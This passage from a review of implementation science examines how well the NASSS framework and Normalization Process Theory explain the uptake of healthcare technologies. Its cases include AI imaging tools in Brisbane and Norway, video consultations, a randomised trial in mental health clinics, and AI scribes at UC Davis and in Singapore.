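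In the business research behind the questionnaire, managers who knew little about a field typically did not find a project complex until they learned more. A team that rates its project before launch may therefore underestimate its complexity, and the same people may rate it higher a year later even if the project has not changed. Acting on the ratings can also distort a test of how well they predict outcomes. If a team finds four complex domains, simplifies three and succeeds, the original ratings will look wrong even though they prompted the changes.

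### Chest scans in Brisbane

Hospital imaging was among the first areas where researchers applied NASSS to AI, in early studies such as *Implementation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications in radiology*, which covered seven Dutch hospitals. More recently, *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) followed one tool from before its launch into routine use, through interviews with staff at a large public hospital in Brisbane, Australia. The tool is a commercial product that marks possible problems on chest CT scans. Four radiologists had tried it in 2021 and spoke well of it.

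The researchers conducted 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers (the staff who take the images). Sixteen took place in the year before the launch, nine during the eight-week rollout and 18 in the year after. The team counted every barrier and enabler that people mentioned and sorted them by NASSS domain. The raw counts are misleading because the number of interviews differed so much between stages, so the table also gives the average per interview in brackets.

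| | Before | Rollout | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All barriers | 56 (3.5) | 55 (6.1) | 82 (4.6) |
| Technology barriers | 12 (0.8) | 31 (3.4) | 41 (2.3) |
| Organisation barriers | 26 (1.6) | 14 (1.6) | 18 (1.0) |
| All enablers | 18 (1.1) | 14 (1.6) | 33 (1.8) |

The number of barriers per interview peaked during the rollout and then fell, though it stayed above the starting level. The raw count was highest later, in the year after launch.

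Before the launch, staff worried mainly about poor planning and training but hoped the tool would save time. During the rollout, they complained of false alarms and many extra images that nobody had told them how to use. Some later found the tool of limited use as a second check after reading the scan themselves, while others ignored it. One senior radiologist compared it to a trainee with "clever ideas, but they're all wrong", and another waited hours to sign finished reports in case its results arrived later.

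The hospital also changed as staffing improved and the backlog of scans shrank, so a tool meant to speed up reporting became less useful. Its value fell partly for reasons unrelated to the software. NASSS is meant to reveal this kind of interaction between domains, which may not appear in a list of barriers.

Naicker and colleagues argue that bad first experiences left lasting distrust even after some faults had been fixed. That is plausible, but continuing false alarms could explain the distrust just as well. The main improvement was in links with other software, and staff still reported problems with accuracy and speed a year later. Only nine people gave interviews at more than one stage, so some of the apparent change in attitudes may be due to different people being interviewed. The study also has no usage logs, and it sorts barriers by domain without rating any domain as simple, complicated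 or complex. It shows how a promising trial among four enthusiasts can turn into patchy use across a department, but it does not test the prediction.

### Fracture detection in Norway

An imaging tool was better received at Vestre Viken, a Norwegian health trust that serves about 500,000 people. In *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues (2026) followed the trust from 2020 to 2024 as it bought and introduced BoneView, which checks X-rays for broken bones. They conducted 65 interviews, observed staff and meetings, and shared their findings with the project team as they went. The trust introduced BoneView at all five sites between August and December 2023.

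Previously, patients went back to the emergency department after their X-ray and often waited hours for a radiologist to read it. Now the radiographer acts on BoneView's result. Patients go to the orthopaedic team if BoneView's confidence score for a fracture is above 90 per cent, and most go home if it is below 50 per cent. A radiologist reads the X-rays in between straight away and checks all the others the next day, so the hospital can call back anyone with a missed fracture.

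In the first six months, 1,500 patients went home immediately, and the trust estimates that patients saved 55 days of waiting in total, or about 53 minutes each if only those 1,500 saved time. The trust also reports 15 fewer emergency consultations a day. That would be about 2,700 over six months, so the consultation figure and the 1,500 must count different things.

Even this fairly simple use of AI required a lot of local work. BoneView already had European safety certification, but radiologists lacked confidence in it until the trust had tested it on 1,600 of its own images. Radiographers became its main users, yet nobody had consulted them before the launch, and some objected to the extra responsibility without more training or pay. Results took one to five minutes to arrive. The imaging department paid for the software, while most of the benefit went to patients and the emergency department.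 Under NASSS, this split is a risk to long-term funding, and a study of radiologists' attitudes alone would probably have missed it.

The contrast with Brisbane suggests that complexity depends on how a hospital uses a product as well as on the product itself. Both hospitals bought approved imaging software, but at Vestre Viken each result had an agreed consequence for the patient, while in Brisbane the results arrived as extra images with no agreed use. The Norwegian trust also chose a task where a mistake would usually do little harm. With only two cases, which also differ in country, body part and product, we can't tell which difference mattered most. The Norwegian study also doesn't show that BoneView will spread. The region's other health trusts had an option to buy it, but the study covers only early use at Vestre Viken.

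Severinsen and colleagues found NASSS useful but awkward. They did not think fractures were a single condition, so they used the condition domain for findings that fitted nowhere else. Each domain also held so much material that they had to subdivide it, which made it harder to follow how work changed over time. They therefore added a second theory, which treats new software as an extension of the systems and routines already in place.

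### Video consultations before and during the pandemic

Video consultations are a hard case for NASSS because their use changed so quickly. In the 2018 paper, Greenhalgh and colleagues examined them domain by domain. Video did fairly well for routine diabetes check-ups and follow-up after cancer surgery, which were simple. Diabetes in pregnancy was complex because it can change quickly and harm the baby, and the lead doctor offered video to only 3 per cent of patients. Heart failure was also complex because nurses wanted to examine swollen legs and listen to the heart. The nurses held fewer than 20 video consultations in a clinic with several hundred patients.

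The other domains also posed problems. The hospital had strong leadership, but its computers were old and it had few spare staff. Some clinicians did not want to act as technical helpers. Nobody knew whether video would save money, and there was no easy way to secure a nationally approved payment. Some clinics had at least four complex domains, which under NASSS implied that video consultations would not become mainstream.

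Then COVID-19 made clinic visits an infection risk, and from March 2020 health services in many countries moved consultations to telephone and video within weeks. The US government said it would not penalise clinicians who in good faith used ordinary apps such as Skype and FaceTime, the same two apps that the British clinics had struggled to build a service around. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay for many more remote visits.

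The pandemic refuted the prediction if the earlier ratings describe video consultations in general, but not if they describe video consultations in Britain between about 2011 and 2017, because several domains had since changed. Remote care became far more valuable once in-person care was dangerous. Payment and privacy rules loosened, and organisations that had seen little need to change now had no choice.

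The second reading is more convincing, because there is separate evidence for these changes. New payment rules, for example, have dates that anyone can check without knowing how many people used video. Arguing only that the domains "must have become simpler" because use rose would be circular. But this defence reduces the prediction to a conditional one, that a programme will rarely become mainstream while several domains stay complex. Nothing in NASSS indicated that the domains were about to change, so someone who relied on it in 2019 to decide against investing in video would have been badly unprepared for the rise in use.

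A conditional prediction can still be tested. The pandemic did not make a swollen leg easier to examine by video, so video use should have grown less in heart failure care than in routine diabetes care. It should also have fallen further where emergency payment rules lapsed than where they became permanent. These comparisons would be more informative than the overall rise in remote care, which also includes many telephone calls.

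### AI scribes and unsettled rules

AI scribes pose a different problem because they spread quickly, as in the Spanish hospital network, while their legal position was still unclear. An emergency removed the obstacles to video, but none did so for AI scribes.

The spread of scribes is consistent with the prediction if only the wider context is complex, as in the illustrative ratings, because one difficult domain may slow a project without stopping it. It would count against NASSS only if there had been good reason beforehand to rate several domains as complex.

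The NASSS framework largely assumes that an organisation decides whether to adopt a tool, typically through a board that allocates a budget. Unsettled regulation can then delay adoption, because a hospital's lawyers may refuse to sign. But a doctor can start a free trial without involving the board or the lawyers, and without a budget. In that case, legal complexity may do little to slow first use but cause problems later, when a regulator intervenes or the hospital has to decide whether to pay. For tools that individuals can start using on their own, it would make sense to rate the wider context separately for the individual and the organisation.

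It is also too early to count scribes as a lasting success, because the studies so far do not show whether use continues after special support ends. The wider wording of 2018 can also be defended whatever happens. If scribes become routine but save only a few minutes a day, a defender could say that they failed to deliver their intended outputs. To prevent this, researchers would have to write down the intended outputs before the launch.

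### Ratings made after the outcome

Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues (2023), in *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time*, found 57 studies that had applied the framework by the end of 2022. Most of these, 33, applied it after implementation, while 15 applied it beforehand, eight during implementation and one at several points. Barriers were most common in the organisation domain (47 studies), often because of a shortage of staff or equipment. Enablers were most common in the value domain (45 studies). The studies often left out the domain for adaptation over time, although it bears most directly on lasting use.

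Someone who knows that a project failed can easily find complexity in it, because every project has some. Nearly all of the 57 studies reported barriers and enablers in several domains. A barrier in a domain doesn't necessarily mean that the domain would be rated complex, but if most projects are complex in several domains, the number of complex domains will not distinguish successes from failures.

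Abimbola, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare*, defend explaining a programme's results after the event. They argue that programmes almost never go to plan, so the reasons for a result often emerge only afterwards. Their example is HealthTracker, Australian software that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and suggests treatment. It led staff to check more patients for risk factors in a trial at 60 general practices and Aboriginal health services, but uptake in ordinary use was patchy.

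Their analysis, which includes five new interviews with members of the research team, gives a believable account of why. Using HealthTracker took more time than the payment for a standard consultation covered. The national college of general practitioners ended its partnership with the software's developer after members complained that the software slowed their systems. The trial team had also kept the intervention largely fixed to get clean results, but practices needed to adapt it. This account can help the next team, but it can't test the prediction, because the researchers knew the result before they began. The interviewees had run the programme themselves, so they may have found it easier to see faults in the payment system than in their own decisions.

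Ratings made after the outcome can count as a test only if the raters don't know what happened. Researchers could give them the original business plans and meeting notes, with names and later events removed, and ask them to rate each domain. This would be difficult for famous cases such as video consultations, but feasible for hundreds of little-known hospital projects.

Such a test would also need simpler projects for comparison. Suppose that 80 of 100 projects are complex in several domains, and that eight of those become mainstream, as do two of the 20 simpler ones. The success rate is 10 per cent in both groups, so most projects fail and complexity makes no difference. The 72 failures among the complex projects would still look like strong support for NASSS to anyone who examined only those projects. The six original programmes are too few to rule out the possibility that complexity makes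 no difference, and a collection of failed projects cannot rule it out, however large.

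## Normalisation: how a tool becomes ordinary work

At Vestre Viken, the fracture tool became useful because staff had settled who would act on each result. Normalization Process Theory (NPT) is about this kind of work. CFIR lists conditions and NASSS rates difficulties, whereas NPT is meant to explain why use lasts. According to NPT, a new practice becomes ordinary because people keep working to make it so, and it fades when they stop.

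May and Finch (2009), in *Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices*, start from the question "what is the work?" They call people's intentions "necessary, but not sufficient". According to the reviews they cite, psychological theories of intention explain at most a quarter of the variation in what people go on to do.

### Four kinds of work

NPT divides the work into four "mechanisms", each with four components.

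| Mechanism | What people have to do | Components in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Make sense of the practice | See how it differs from existing practice; agree on its purpose; understand one's own tasks; see its value |
| Cognitive participation | Commit to it | Get it started; accept it as a proper part of the job; bring others in; decide how to keep it going |
| Collective action | Carry it out | Fit it into everyday tasks; keep trust and confidence in it; give the work to people with the right skills; secure money and management support |
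| Reflexive monitoring | Judge it | Gather information on its effects; judge it as a group; judge it as individuals; change it in response |

In an invented example, a general practice has five doctors, a manager and two secretaries. One doctor has tried an AI scribe and wants everyone to use it. A real pilot in surgeries and hospital clinics across two English counties serves as a comparison. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, through interviews with 45 people and 16 hours of observation.

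Coherence is the first difficulty. The keen doctor wants to type less, and a colleague wants fuller notes in case a patient sues. A third already writes two-line notes in seconds and sees no problem to solve. In the real pilot, one GP said that catching up on the last consultation took five minutes with the AI's notes and 20 seconds with their own. Even if the doctors agree at the start, they may change their minds after using the tool. May and Finch describe a service in which specialists diagnosed skin disease from digital images. Staff had agreed on what the service was, but the doctors then found they missed what they used to learn by meeting the patient.

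The practice also needs cognitive participation, which means that someone has to lead and the others have to accept the scribe as part of their job. Not everyone has the same say in this. In the skin service, consultants could negotiate whether and how to join, while nurses often had to take part. The secretaries in the invented practice may first hear of the scribe when they receive its letters.

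Collective action is the daily work of using the tool. Each doctor asks the patient for consent, starts the recording, stops it before the next patient comes in and checks the draft. Doctors also have to say aloud what they would normally only think. One GP in the pilot spoke as if there were "a ghost in the room" and felt "a bit more robotic". The secretaries' work changes too. One secretary in the pilot thought there could be 50 types of referral form and wished the scribe would fill them in.

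After a month the practice reviews how well the scribe is working, a step called reflexive monitoring. Each doctor has an opinion, and together they might ask for shorter notes or stop using the scribe for some kinds of visit. This was hard in the pilot because people could not say reliably how much time they had saved, and because the supplier had to validate template changes for the scribe built into the health record. May and Finch think that a shift from explicit to unspoken judgement is a sign that a way of working has become routine. So once nobody holds meetings about the scribe, its use may well be routine, although it could also mean that everyone has stopped using it.

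The four kinds of work happen at the same time and affect one another. A bad month with the scribe can change a doctor's view of what it is for. May and Finch hold that a practice lasts only through continuous investment, so the work never finishes. When a new doctor joins, or the supplier replaces the software's underlying model, people have to do some of the work again.

### The NoMAD questionnaire

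Testing the theory requires a way to measure this work. In *Improving the normalization of complex interventions*, Finch, Girling and colleagues (2018) developed NoMAD, a questionnaire in which staff rate their agreement with 20 statements on a five-point scale. The examples below are reworded for an AI scribe.

| Mechanism | Statements | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4 | I can see the scribe's potential value for my work | 0.71 |
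| Cognitive participation | 4 | Using the scribe is a legitimate part of my role | 0.81 |
| Collective action | 7 | I can easily fit the scribe into my existing work | 0.78 |
| Reflexive monitoring | 5 | Staff agree that the scribe is worthwhile | 0.65 |

Reliability here means how consistently people answer the statements in a group, and researchers usually want a value of at least 0.7. All 20 statements together scored 0.89. The data came from 831 questionnaires in six projects, including a smoking cessation scheme and a sports programme. However, only 413 people answered every statement about the four mechanisms in the longer trial version.

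Three extra questions cover how familiar the practice feels, whether it is a normal part of the person's work now, and whether it will become one. The overall NoMAD score correlated at 0.48 with ratings of the practice as normal now and at 0.58 with ratings of whether it would become normal. Both correlations are moderate, and they come from the same people answering the same questionnaire on the same day. Finch and colleagues said researchers still had to check whether the scores were associated with actual implementation outcomes. They also warned that a high score on one statement can mean different things in different settings, since a tool that clearly differs from usual practice may be welcome in one clinic and a nuisance in another.

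### The first direct test

*Development of a theory of implementation and integration* (2009) concluded that NPT merited formal testing. Researchers then used the theory widely without testing it. *Using Normalization Process Theory in feasibility studies and process evaluations* (May, Cummings and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 108 studies based on it. Of these, 96 per cent used interviews or other qualitative methods, alone or with quantitative ones, and none tested the theory's central predictions by experiment. Many researchers find the theory helpful, though this does not test it. *Application of normalisation process theory in understanding implementation processes*, a review of work in UK primary care, found 25 articles that included reflections on using the theory, and 16 of them reported only advantages.

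Seventeen years after the theory was introduced, Williams, Choy-Brown and colleagues (2026) tested two of its predictions in *Testing normalization process theory in a randomized trial of mental health clinics*. The first was that deliberate effort can increase the four kinds of work. The second was that clinics where staff do more of this work will use a new practice for longer.

The new practice was a digital system for tracking how young people respond to psychotherapy. Before each session, the young person or a carer fills in a short questionnaire about symptoms. The system shows the clinician a green, yellow or red alert, depending on whether treatment is going as expected. It is not an AI tool, but like an AI scribe, it needs front-desk staff, clinicians, technical staff and managers to coordinate.

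The researchers randomly assigned 21 clinics in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada to two groups. Ten clinics received training and technical help. The other 11 received the same, and their leaders also had a year of training, coaching and planning meetings on how to support the new system. Clinicians filled in NoMAD six months after the leadership programme ended. One clinic had closed by then, and the researchers excluded another as an extreme outlier, which left 11 clinics with leadership support and eight without. In these 19 clinics, 144 clinicians responded, a response rate of 85 per cent.

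The results supported the first prediction. The average NoMAD score was 2.47 in clinics with leadership support and 1.73 in the others. After adjustment for clinic size, the effect was d = 1.08 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.52). The statistic d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.08 puts the average clinician in the supported group above about 86 per cent of those in the other group. Because clinics were assigned to the programme at random, this is good evidence that it raised the scores.

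It is weaker evidence for the theory's division into four mechanisms, because the programme raised all of them by almost the same amount, with effects between 0.96 and 1.02. The 20 answers were also very consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.95, so staff may have been expressing a single general opinion of the system in all of them. *Using normalisation process theory (NPT) to explore implementation*, which reflects on applying NPT to a policy on maternal and newborn deaths in Uganda, says that overlap between the mechanisms is a common complaint about the theory.

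### What the scores predicted

To test the second prediction, the researchers used the system's automatic logs to track its use for 16 months after the survey. They compared clinics with high NoMAD scores (at the 75th percentile) to those with low scores (at the 25th). High-scoring clinics were 2.96 times as likely as low-scoring clinics to be using the system in the first month, and 15.71 times as likely by the sixteenth. These estimates adjust for clinic size and for which group the clinic was in.

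The second ratio is so large mostly because the low-scoring clinics used the system so little. Even in high-scoring clinics, where staff reported plenty of the work that NPT describes, the chance of using the system in any given month stayed at about 50 per cent throughout. The ratios therefore imply that the chance in low-scoring clinics fell from about 17 per cent at the start to about 3 per cent at the end.

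The threshold for "using the system" was also low. A clinic met it if at least one young person filled in the questionnaire that month, although the clinics had served an average of 388 young people in the year before the trial. Williams and colleagues argue that any higher number would have been arbitrary because clinics varied greatly in size, and that the data showed a reasonable divide between some use and none. The threshold is a fair way to identify clinics that had dropped the system, but it cannot show whether the system had become ordinary work in the rest.

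A more serious problem is that the link between NoMAD scores and later use is a correlation, even though leadership support was randomly assigned. Staff at a clinic that had already stopped using the system would be unlikely to agree that it was worthwhile, so their low scores would reflect past disuse, which would also predict future disuse. The analysis did not adjust for how much each clinic was using the system at the time of the survey. The finding that use declined more slowly in high-scoring clinics is less open to this objection, because it concerns change after the survey, but it is also less certain (p = 0.032). The 304 monthly observations came from only 19 clinics.

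Besides the four mechanisms, "implementation climate", meaning staff's sense that their clinic expects, supports and rewards use of the system, may also explain the results. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Improving measurement-based care implementation in youth mental health through organizational leadership* (Williams, Ehrhart and colleagues, 2024), found that improvements in climate accounted for about 71 per cent of the leadership programme's effect on how faithfully clinicians used the system in the first year. The programme was designed to improve climate, not to activate NPT's mechanisms. NoMAD also includes questions about management support and resources, so it may partly measure the same thing as the climate questionnaire.

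The results look less favourable when measured by actual use. Williams, Aarons and colleagues (2026) followed the clinics for 35 months in *Effects of a leadership-focused implementation strategy on uptake of digital measurement-based care*. The table shows how many more young people per month the average clinic with leadership support reached than the average clinic without it.

| Month of the trial | Extra young people who filled in a questionnaire | Extra young people whose clinician looked at the result |
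|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 13, as leadership support ended | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 35 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Use in the supported clinics fell steeply between months 13 and 26. In the NoMAD survey, at about month 18, staff in these clinics gave much higher scores than staff elsewhere, even though their use was falling. This is consistent with the finding that higher-scoring clinics kept going longer, but it shows that use can decline even when the average score is good.

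Williams and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. Leaders may have needed the programme's continuing help, although their leadership ratings were still higher six months after it ended. Or the system may have fitted badly with outside policy and the way clinics are paid. The second explanation would support critics who say NPT emphasises what people do at the expense of their circumstances. Although the leadership support had ended, clinics still had the software free of charge, with technical help, until the trial finished, so even these 35 months do not show what happens when a clinic has to pay.

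### Ten junior doctors and a simulated ward round

No comparable test exists for an AI tool. Researchers have instead used NPT to ask staff what work a tool would require. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* (Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues, 2026), ten first-year doctors who had never used an AI scribe tried one on simulated orthopaedic ward rounds after a ten-minute demonstration. Each doctor led a round at least once and operated the scribe at least once, then was interviewed for 20 to 30 minutes.

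The doctors liked the AI tool, which drafted notes from recordings of ward rounds. At their hospital, first-year doctors write all the ward-round notes and discharge summaries, often hours after seeing the patient. Several pointed out that someone would have to check the AI's drafts, one of which had changed Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing, to "axial dressing". One suggested that a single doctor could check and print all the notes while the others dealt with urgent jobs. They also foresaw problems. The hospital still used paper charts, so staff would have to print and file each note. Some patients with dementia or delirium could not consent to being recorded. Senior doctors, who do not write the notes and would gain less, might resist changing how they run the round.

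Simulation is a good way to uncover tasks that nobody would list in advance. The doctors noticed, for instance, that teams leave a lot unsaid on a ward round, so someone would have to say aloud whether a patient was on antibiotics for the scribe to work. The English pilot supports this point, since clinicians there did have to change how they spoke.

But the study cannot show whether anyone would keep doing this work on a busy ward for a year. Junior doctors predicted that their seniors would resist, but Bracken and colleagues interviewed no seniors. Reflexive monitoring is especially hard to simulate because it depends on experiencing the consequences of using a tool, such as a wrong dose in a real patient's notes. The researchers also based their interview questions on NPT, so the answers were likely to fit its four headings.

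Saving time is the least certain of the hoped-for benefits. In the English pilot, many clinicians spent a lot of time cutting irrelevant detail from the drafts and adding what was missing, and they reported at most modest time savings. The junior doctors could still be right that the tool would save them time, because a doctor with 15 notes to write after a round has more to gain than a GP who types two lines during the visit.

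Asking people about a tool they have never seen reveals even less about use. Barrado-Martín, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipated Barriers and Facilitators to the Implementation of an AI Tool*, interviewed 18 hospital staff and shadowed four others before a trial of software that recommends where to put air filters. Some said they couldn't judge the tool without seeing it or knowing its results. The interviews did reveal a dispute about ownership, with one clinical staff member insisting that "it shouldn't be us who needs to check it". That is useful for a project team to know before launch, whether or not it predicts how much people will use the software.

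### A tool that one clinician can use alone

Most of this assumes that a group is introducing something together, but many of the Atlanta hospital doctors took up AI without waiting for their hospital to endorse it. A doctor working alone can figure out what a chatbot is good for, decide to use it, type a question about a rare side effect and judge the answer. NPT allows for this, since some of its components concern individual understanding and judgement. But May and Finch also say that people must *collectively* invest meaning, commitment, effort and understanding for a practice to continue. If the doctor is still using the chatbot three years later and nobody else has contributed, that collective work was unnecessary.

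The English pilot gives this argument some support. Clinicians used two kinds of scribe. One was built into the health record and needed a lot of joint work on templates, testing and approval. The other was a separate phone app, and doctors copied its notes into the record by hand. Those who already knew the app generally preferred it, and none of the participants wanted a full rollout of the built-in version yet. But the pilot was too short to show which would last, and people often prefer what they are used to.

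NoMAD scores would also be misleading for someone who uses a tool alone. About half of the 20 statements concern colleagues, managers, training or resources. A doctor who consults a chatbot every day without telling anyone could disagree with most of those and get a low score, even though using the chatbot is already a habit.

Defenders of NPT could reply that such habits lie outside the theory, because May and Finch restrict it to deliberate action in formal organisations and exclude informal customs. That reply would save the theory from refutation, but NPT would then not cover one of the main ways AI tools enter clinics.

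A better defence is that one clinician's use of a tool usually soon involves other people. An AI scribe records everyone in the conversation. A doctor in a consulting room can ask each patient for consent, but this is harder on a ward round. The junior doctors worried that the team would end up with two ways of writing notes if some patients could not or would not consent. One also doubted that everyone would be happy with a device listening in the background. These problems need a rule that the whole team follows.

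Notes are also shared, so a scribe that saves time for the doctor who produces a note can slow down everyone who reads it. Some clinicians in the pilot feared that the AI's summaries would not remind them of the patient as their own did, and a colleague who had never met the patient would depend on the text even more. The doctor using the scribe may not notice the delay unless others complain.

An individual doctor cannot settle who is responsible for mistakes either. Bracken and colleagues describe the legal position as uncertain when a clinician signs a note that software drafted. Employers and insurers have to take a position on responsibility, even if they do so only after doctors have started using the tool.

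Colleagues' trust may be the most fragile of these. Nurses and physiotherapists act on the notes, and if they suspect that nobody checks the drafts, they will go back to asking the doctor in person. In the skin service, doctors became less confident over time in diagnosing from images, even though nurses, doctors and patients continued to trust one another.

This defence is convincing for AI scribes, and it fits the experience of general practitioners who gave up a scribe for lack of support from their practice. *The MediVoice implementation journey*, a report on a scribe developed by a Singapore health system, also fits: it found that wider use required engaged leaders, user champions and training for each role. The defence is much less convincing for a chatbot that a doctor uses to look something up, because nobody is recorded and the answer need not enter the notes. Liability and trust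 still matter if the answer changes a patient's treatment, much as they do when a doctor consults a textbook.

Tools whose output reaches more people other than the user therefore seem to need more collective work. Researchers could test this by following doctors who start using AI on their own. Doctors should keep using scribes longer in practices that have agreed on consent and the format of notes, while agreements about chatbots should make little difference to how long doctors use them to look things up. If doctors kept using scribes just as long without such agreements, NPT would be wrong about the kind of AI tool it seems to fit best.

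## Adaptation: how users, organisations and suppliers change the tool and the work

Much of the work that NPT describes is adaptation. For example, a doctor learns to think aloud for the microphone, and a practice agrees on how to ask for consent. Diffusion researchers long overlooked such changes but gave them much more attention between 1980 and 2000.

### Reinvention and mutual adaptation

Rice and Rogers (1980), in *Re-invention in the innovation process*, discussed reinvention through the case of Dial-A-Ride, a service in which small buses with flexible routes took passengers to the regular bus lines. They classified the influences on reinvention along two dimensions, whether a change is intentional and where it comes from, which together give four types. One way to apply this to an AI scribe would be:

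| Source of the change | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| User | A doctor builds a template for the sections the scribe leaves out | A doctor ignores the training and never finds a useful function |
| Supplier | The supplier shortens the standard note | An update that fixes one fault also alters the style of the notes |

One bus service is weak evidence for a general scheme. But the column for unintentional changes is useful, because a survey that asks people what they have changed will miss changes they didn't notice making.

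Reinvention refers to changes in the innovation, whereas Leonard-Barton (1988), in *Implementation as mutual adaptation of technology and organization*, described implementation as the technology and the organisation both changing to fit each other. A university that rewrites its exams because students have chatbots is adapting in this sense. She added in *The role of process innovation and adaptation in attaining strategic technological capability* (1991) that the greater the benefits an organisation wants from a new system, the more it should expect to change itself.

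The AI projects described so far fit this idea. Vestre Viken let many patients go home sooner, but only after it changed who acts on an X-ray. AI scribes leave most of a clinic's routines unchanged and save modest amounts of time. These projects don't test the idea, though, because managers are more willing to reorganise a department when they already expect a large benefit.

### The short period after launch

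Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, found that users in three manufacturing and service organisations explored and modified a new technology for only a short time after its introduction. Their ways of using it then became routine, and problems still unsolved often became part of normal practice. Later changes came in bursts rather than gradually, when something unexpected happened or a user made a discovery. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, an account of the research for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that effort to adapt the technology fell sharply after the first few months.

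Orsoni (1996), in *Forces Underlying Patterns of Technological Adaptation in Multiple Service Environments*, a thesis that Tyre supervised, sets out five possible explanations:

- Interrupting work to fix problems is expensive, so it can pay to save them up.
- People look at a tool most critically while it is new, and later come under pressure to get on with their work.
- Users need a period of steady use to see what the last change did.
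- Some changes only work together, because altering one part of a technology means altering others.
- The pattern depends on what the observer measures. A firm that is always changing something seems to improve steadily, even if each of its tools changes in bursts.

When a hospital should offer support depends on which explanation is right. If attention fades, the hospital should concentrate its support in the first weeks after launch, while people are still willing to experiment. If staff are saving up problems, a planned review after six months might work just as well.

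The research covered only a few organisations and concerned technology for producing goods and services, so it may not apply to a scribe that each doctor uses alone. If it does, a doctor who devises a clumsy workaround in the first month may keep it for years, even after the supplier has fixed the fault. But a noticeable update could give people a reason to reconsider how they use the tool.

### Technology in use

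In *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, Orlikowski (2000) distinguishes a technology as an object, such as a program on a computer, from the technology in use, meaning the habits and rules that people develop by using it repeatedly. A program that nobody opens does not shape anyone's work, whatever its designers built into it. Once people do use it, their habits guide how they use it next time, so a way of working can settle. Orlikowski calls this "stabilized-for-now" because people can always start using the tool differently.

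Her evidence comes from Notes, a program for exchanging messages and sharing documents that the American company Lotus released in 1989. She compared several groups of users, including these:

| Group | What they did with Notes | Their circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at a consulting firm | Shared problems and solutions in common databases | Did not have to bill clients for their time; used to helping one another |
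| Most consultants at the same firm | Checked their email now and then | Had to bill their hours; knowing things that colleagues didn't could win promotion |
| Some other consultants there | Replaced faxes and paper memos | Saw a way to become more efficient and get ahead |
| Customer support staff at a software company | Recorded calls, searched old ones for answers and offered colleagues unrequested help | Worked and earned rewards as a team; had practical training |

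Orlikowski shadowed half a dozen of the consulting firm's managers and partners for a few days after their training, and found they used Notes an average of two minutes a day. At the software company, the support database grew from about 4,000 entries in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later. Staff said they could solve up to half of new problems just by searching it.

The support staff also departed from the procedure their managers had planned. They were supposed to enter each call while the customer was on the line, but many found it hard to type and listen at once, so they took notes on paper and entered them afterwards. The managers accepted such workarounds as long as the results were good.

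The two companies are hard to compare directly because the support department used a custom application built on Notes and had better training. The contrast within the consulting firm is more convincing because everyone there had the same software and employer. But the technical staff knew more about computers, so differences in pay and promotion cannot fully explain that contrast.

Orlikowski thinks that the more closely a tool connects to a larger system, the fewer alternative uses it allows. A separate phone app should therefore be easier to adapt than a scribe built into the health record. The English pilot fits this prediction, since the supplier had to validate changes to the built-in scribe's templates.

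### Doctors who adapted and doctors who would not

The University of California, Davis, offered its physicians a scribe from the company Abridge and let them decide whether to use it. After a two-month pilot with 31 physicians, it extended the scribe to its other clinics in four waves between October 2024 and January 2025. In a study published in November 2026, Ketchersid and colleagues interviewed 25 physicians. Seven had never used the scribe, nine used it for one to ten notes a week, and nine used it for more than ten.

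Several users had changed how they worked. One began to announce each topic during the visit ("now we're going to talk about…") so that the AI scribe would divide the note into paragraphs. A few recited the patient's medical history to the scribe before entering the room, because doctors and patients often don't discuss it aloud. Another wrote a preliminary note before the visit and copied the AI draft underneath it. Many used templates and "dot phrases", short codes that expand into standard text, for sections the scribe left out or wrote badly.

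Other physicians expected the scribe to fit their notes. One physician normally copies the previous note and updates it. The scribe could not follow this method or take instructions, so the physician kept deleting and rewriting its text. Another gave the scribe back because it put information in the wrong places and slowed the work. Physicians also agreed that it was little help in recording the physical examination, since they would have to describe each finding aloud in front of the patient.

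Some non-users objected to adapting at all. One regarded giving feedback on an unfinished product as "free labor". Another had heard that the scribe might learn from a doctor's corrections, but objected that they weren't being paid to train it. Several were willing to try it again once it had improved.

The compulsory 11-minute training video contained tips that would have solved or eased many of the problems physicians complained about, but some physicians could not remember its contents or even having watched it. The scribe was so easy to start using that physicians learned by trial and error and missed its more advanced functions. This ease of use, which acceptance models treat as a help, may have limited how well they went on to use the tool.

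The interviews cannot show whether adaptation leads to lasting use, because a doctor who already likes the scribe has more reason to build templates for it. The type of work may also affect use. All seven physicians who had never used the scribe divided their time about equally between clinics and hospital wards, while six of the nine frequent users worked mainly in clinics. The researchers deliberately recruited people with different levels of use, so these proportions do not describe physicians at Davis in general.

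Most of the adaptation described in these interviews was by physicians, who changed how they spoke and wrote but had little power to change the scribe.

### MediVoice: a health system that could change the product

The National University Health System in Singapore was able to change the scribe and the work around it. Singapore's rules on storing identifiable health data ruled out commercial suppliers, so the health system built its own scribe, MediVoice, which combined Amazon's speech recognition with Claude 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. *The MediVoice implementation journey* describes four rounds of testing, which began in October 2024.

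| Round | What staff used it for | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversations with inpatients' families | 1 week | 6 physicians |
| 2 | Full assessments of older inpatients | 2 weeks | 8 physicians |
| 3 | Nurses' notes on the wards | 4 weeks | 29 nurses |
| 4 | Various tasks with inpatients and outpatients | 4 weeks | 30 users |

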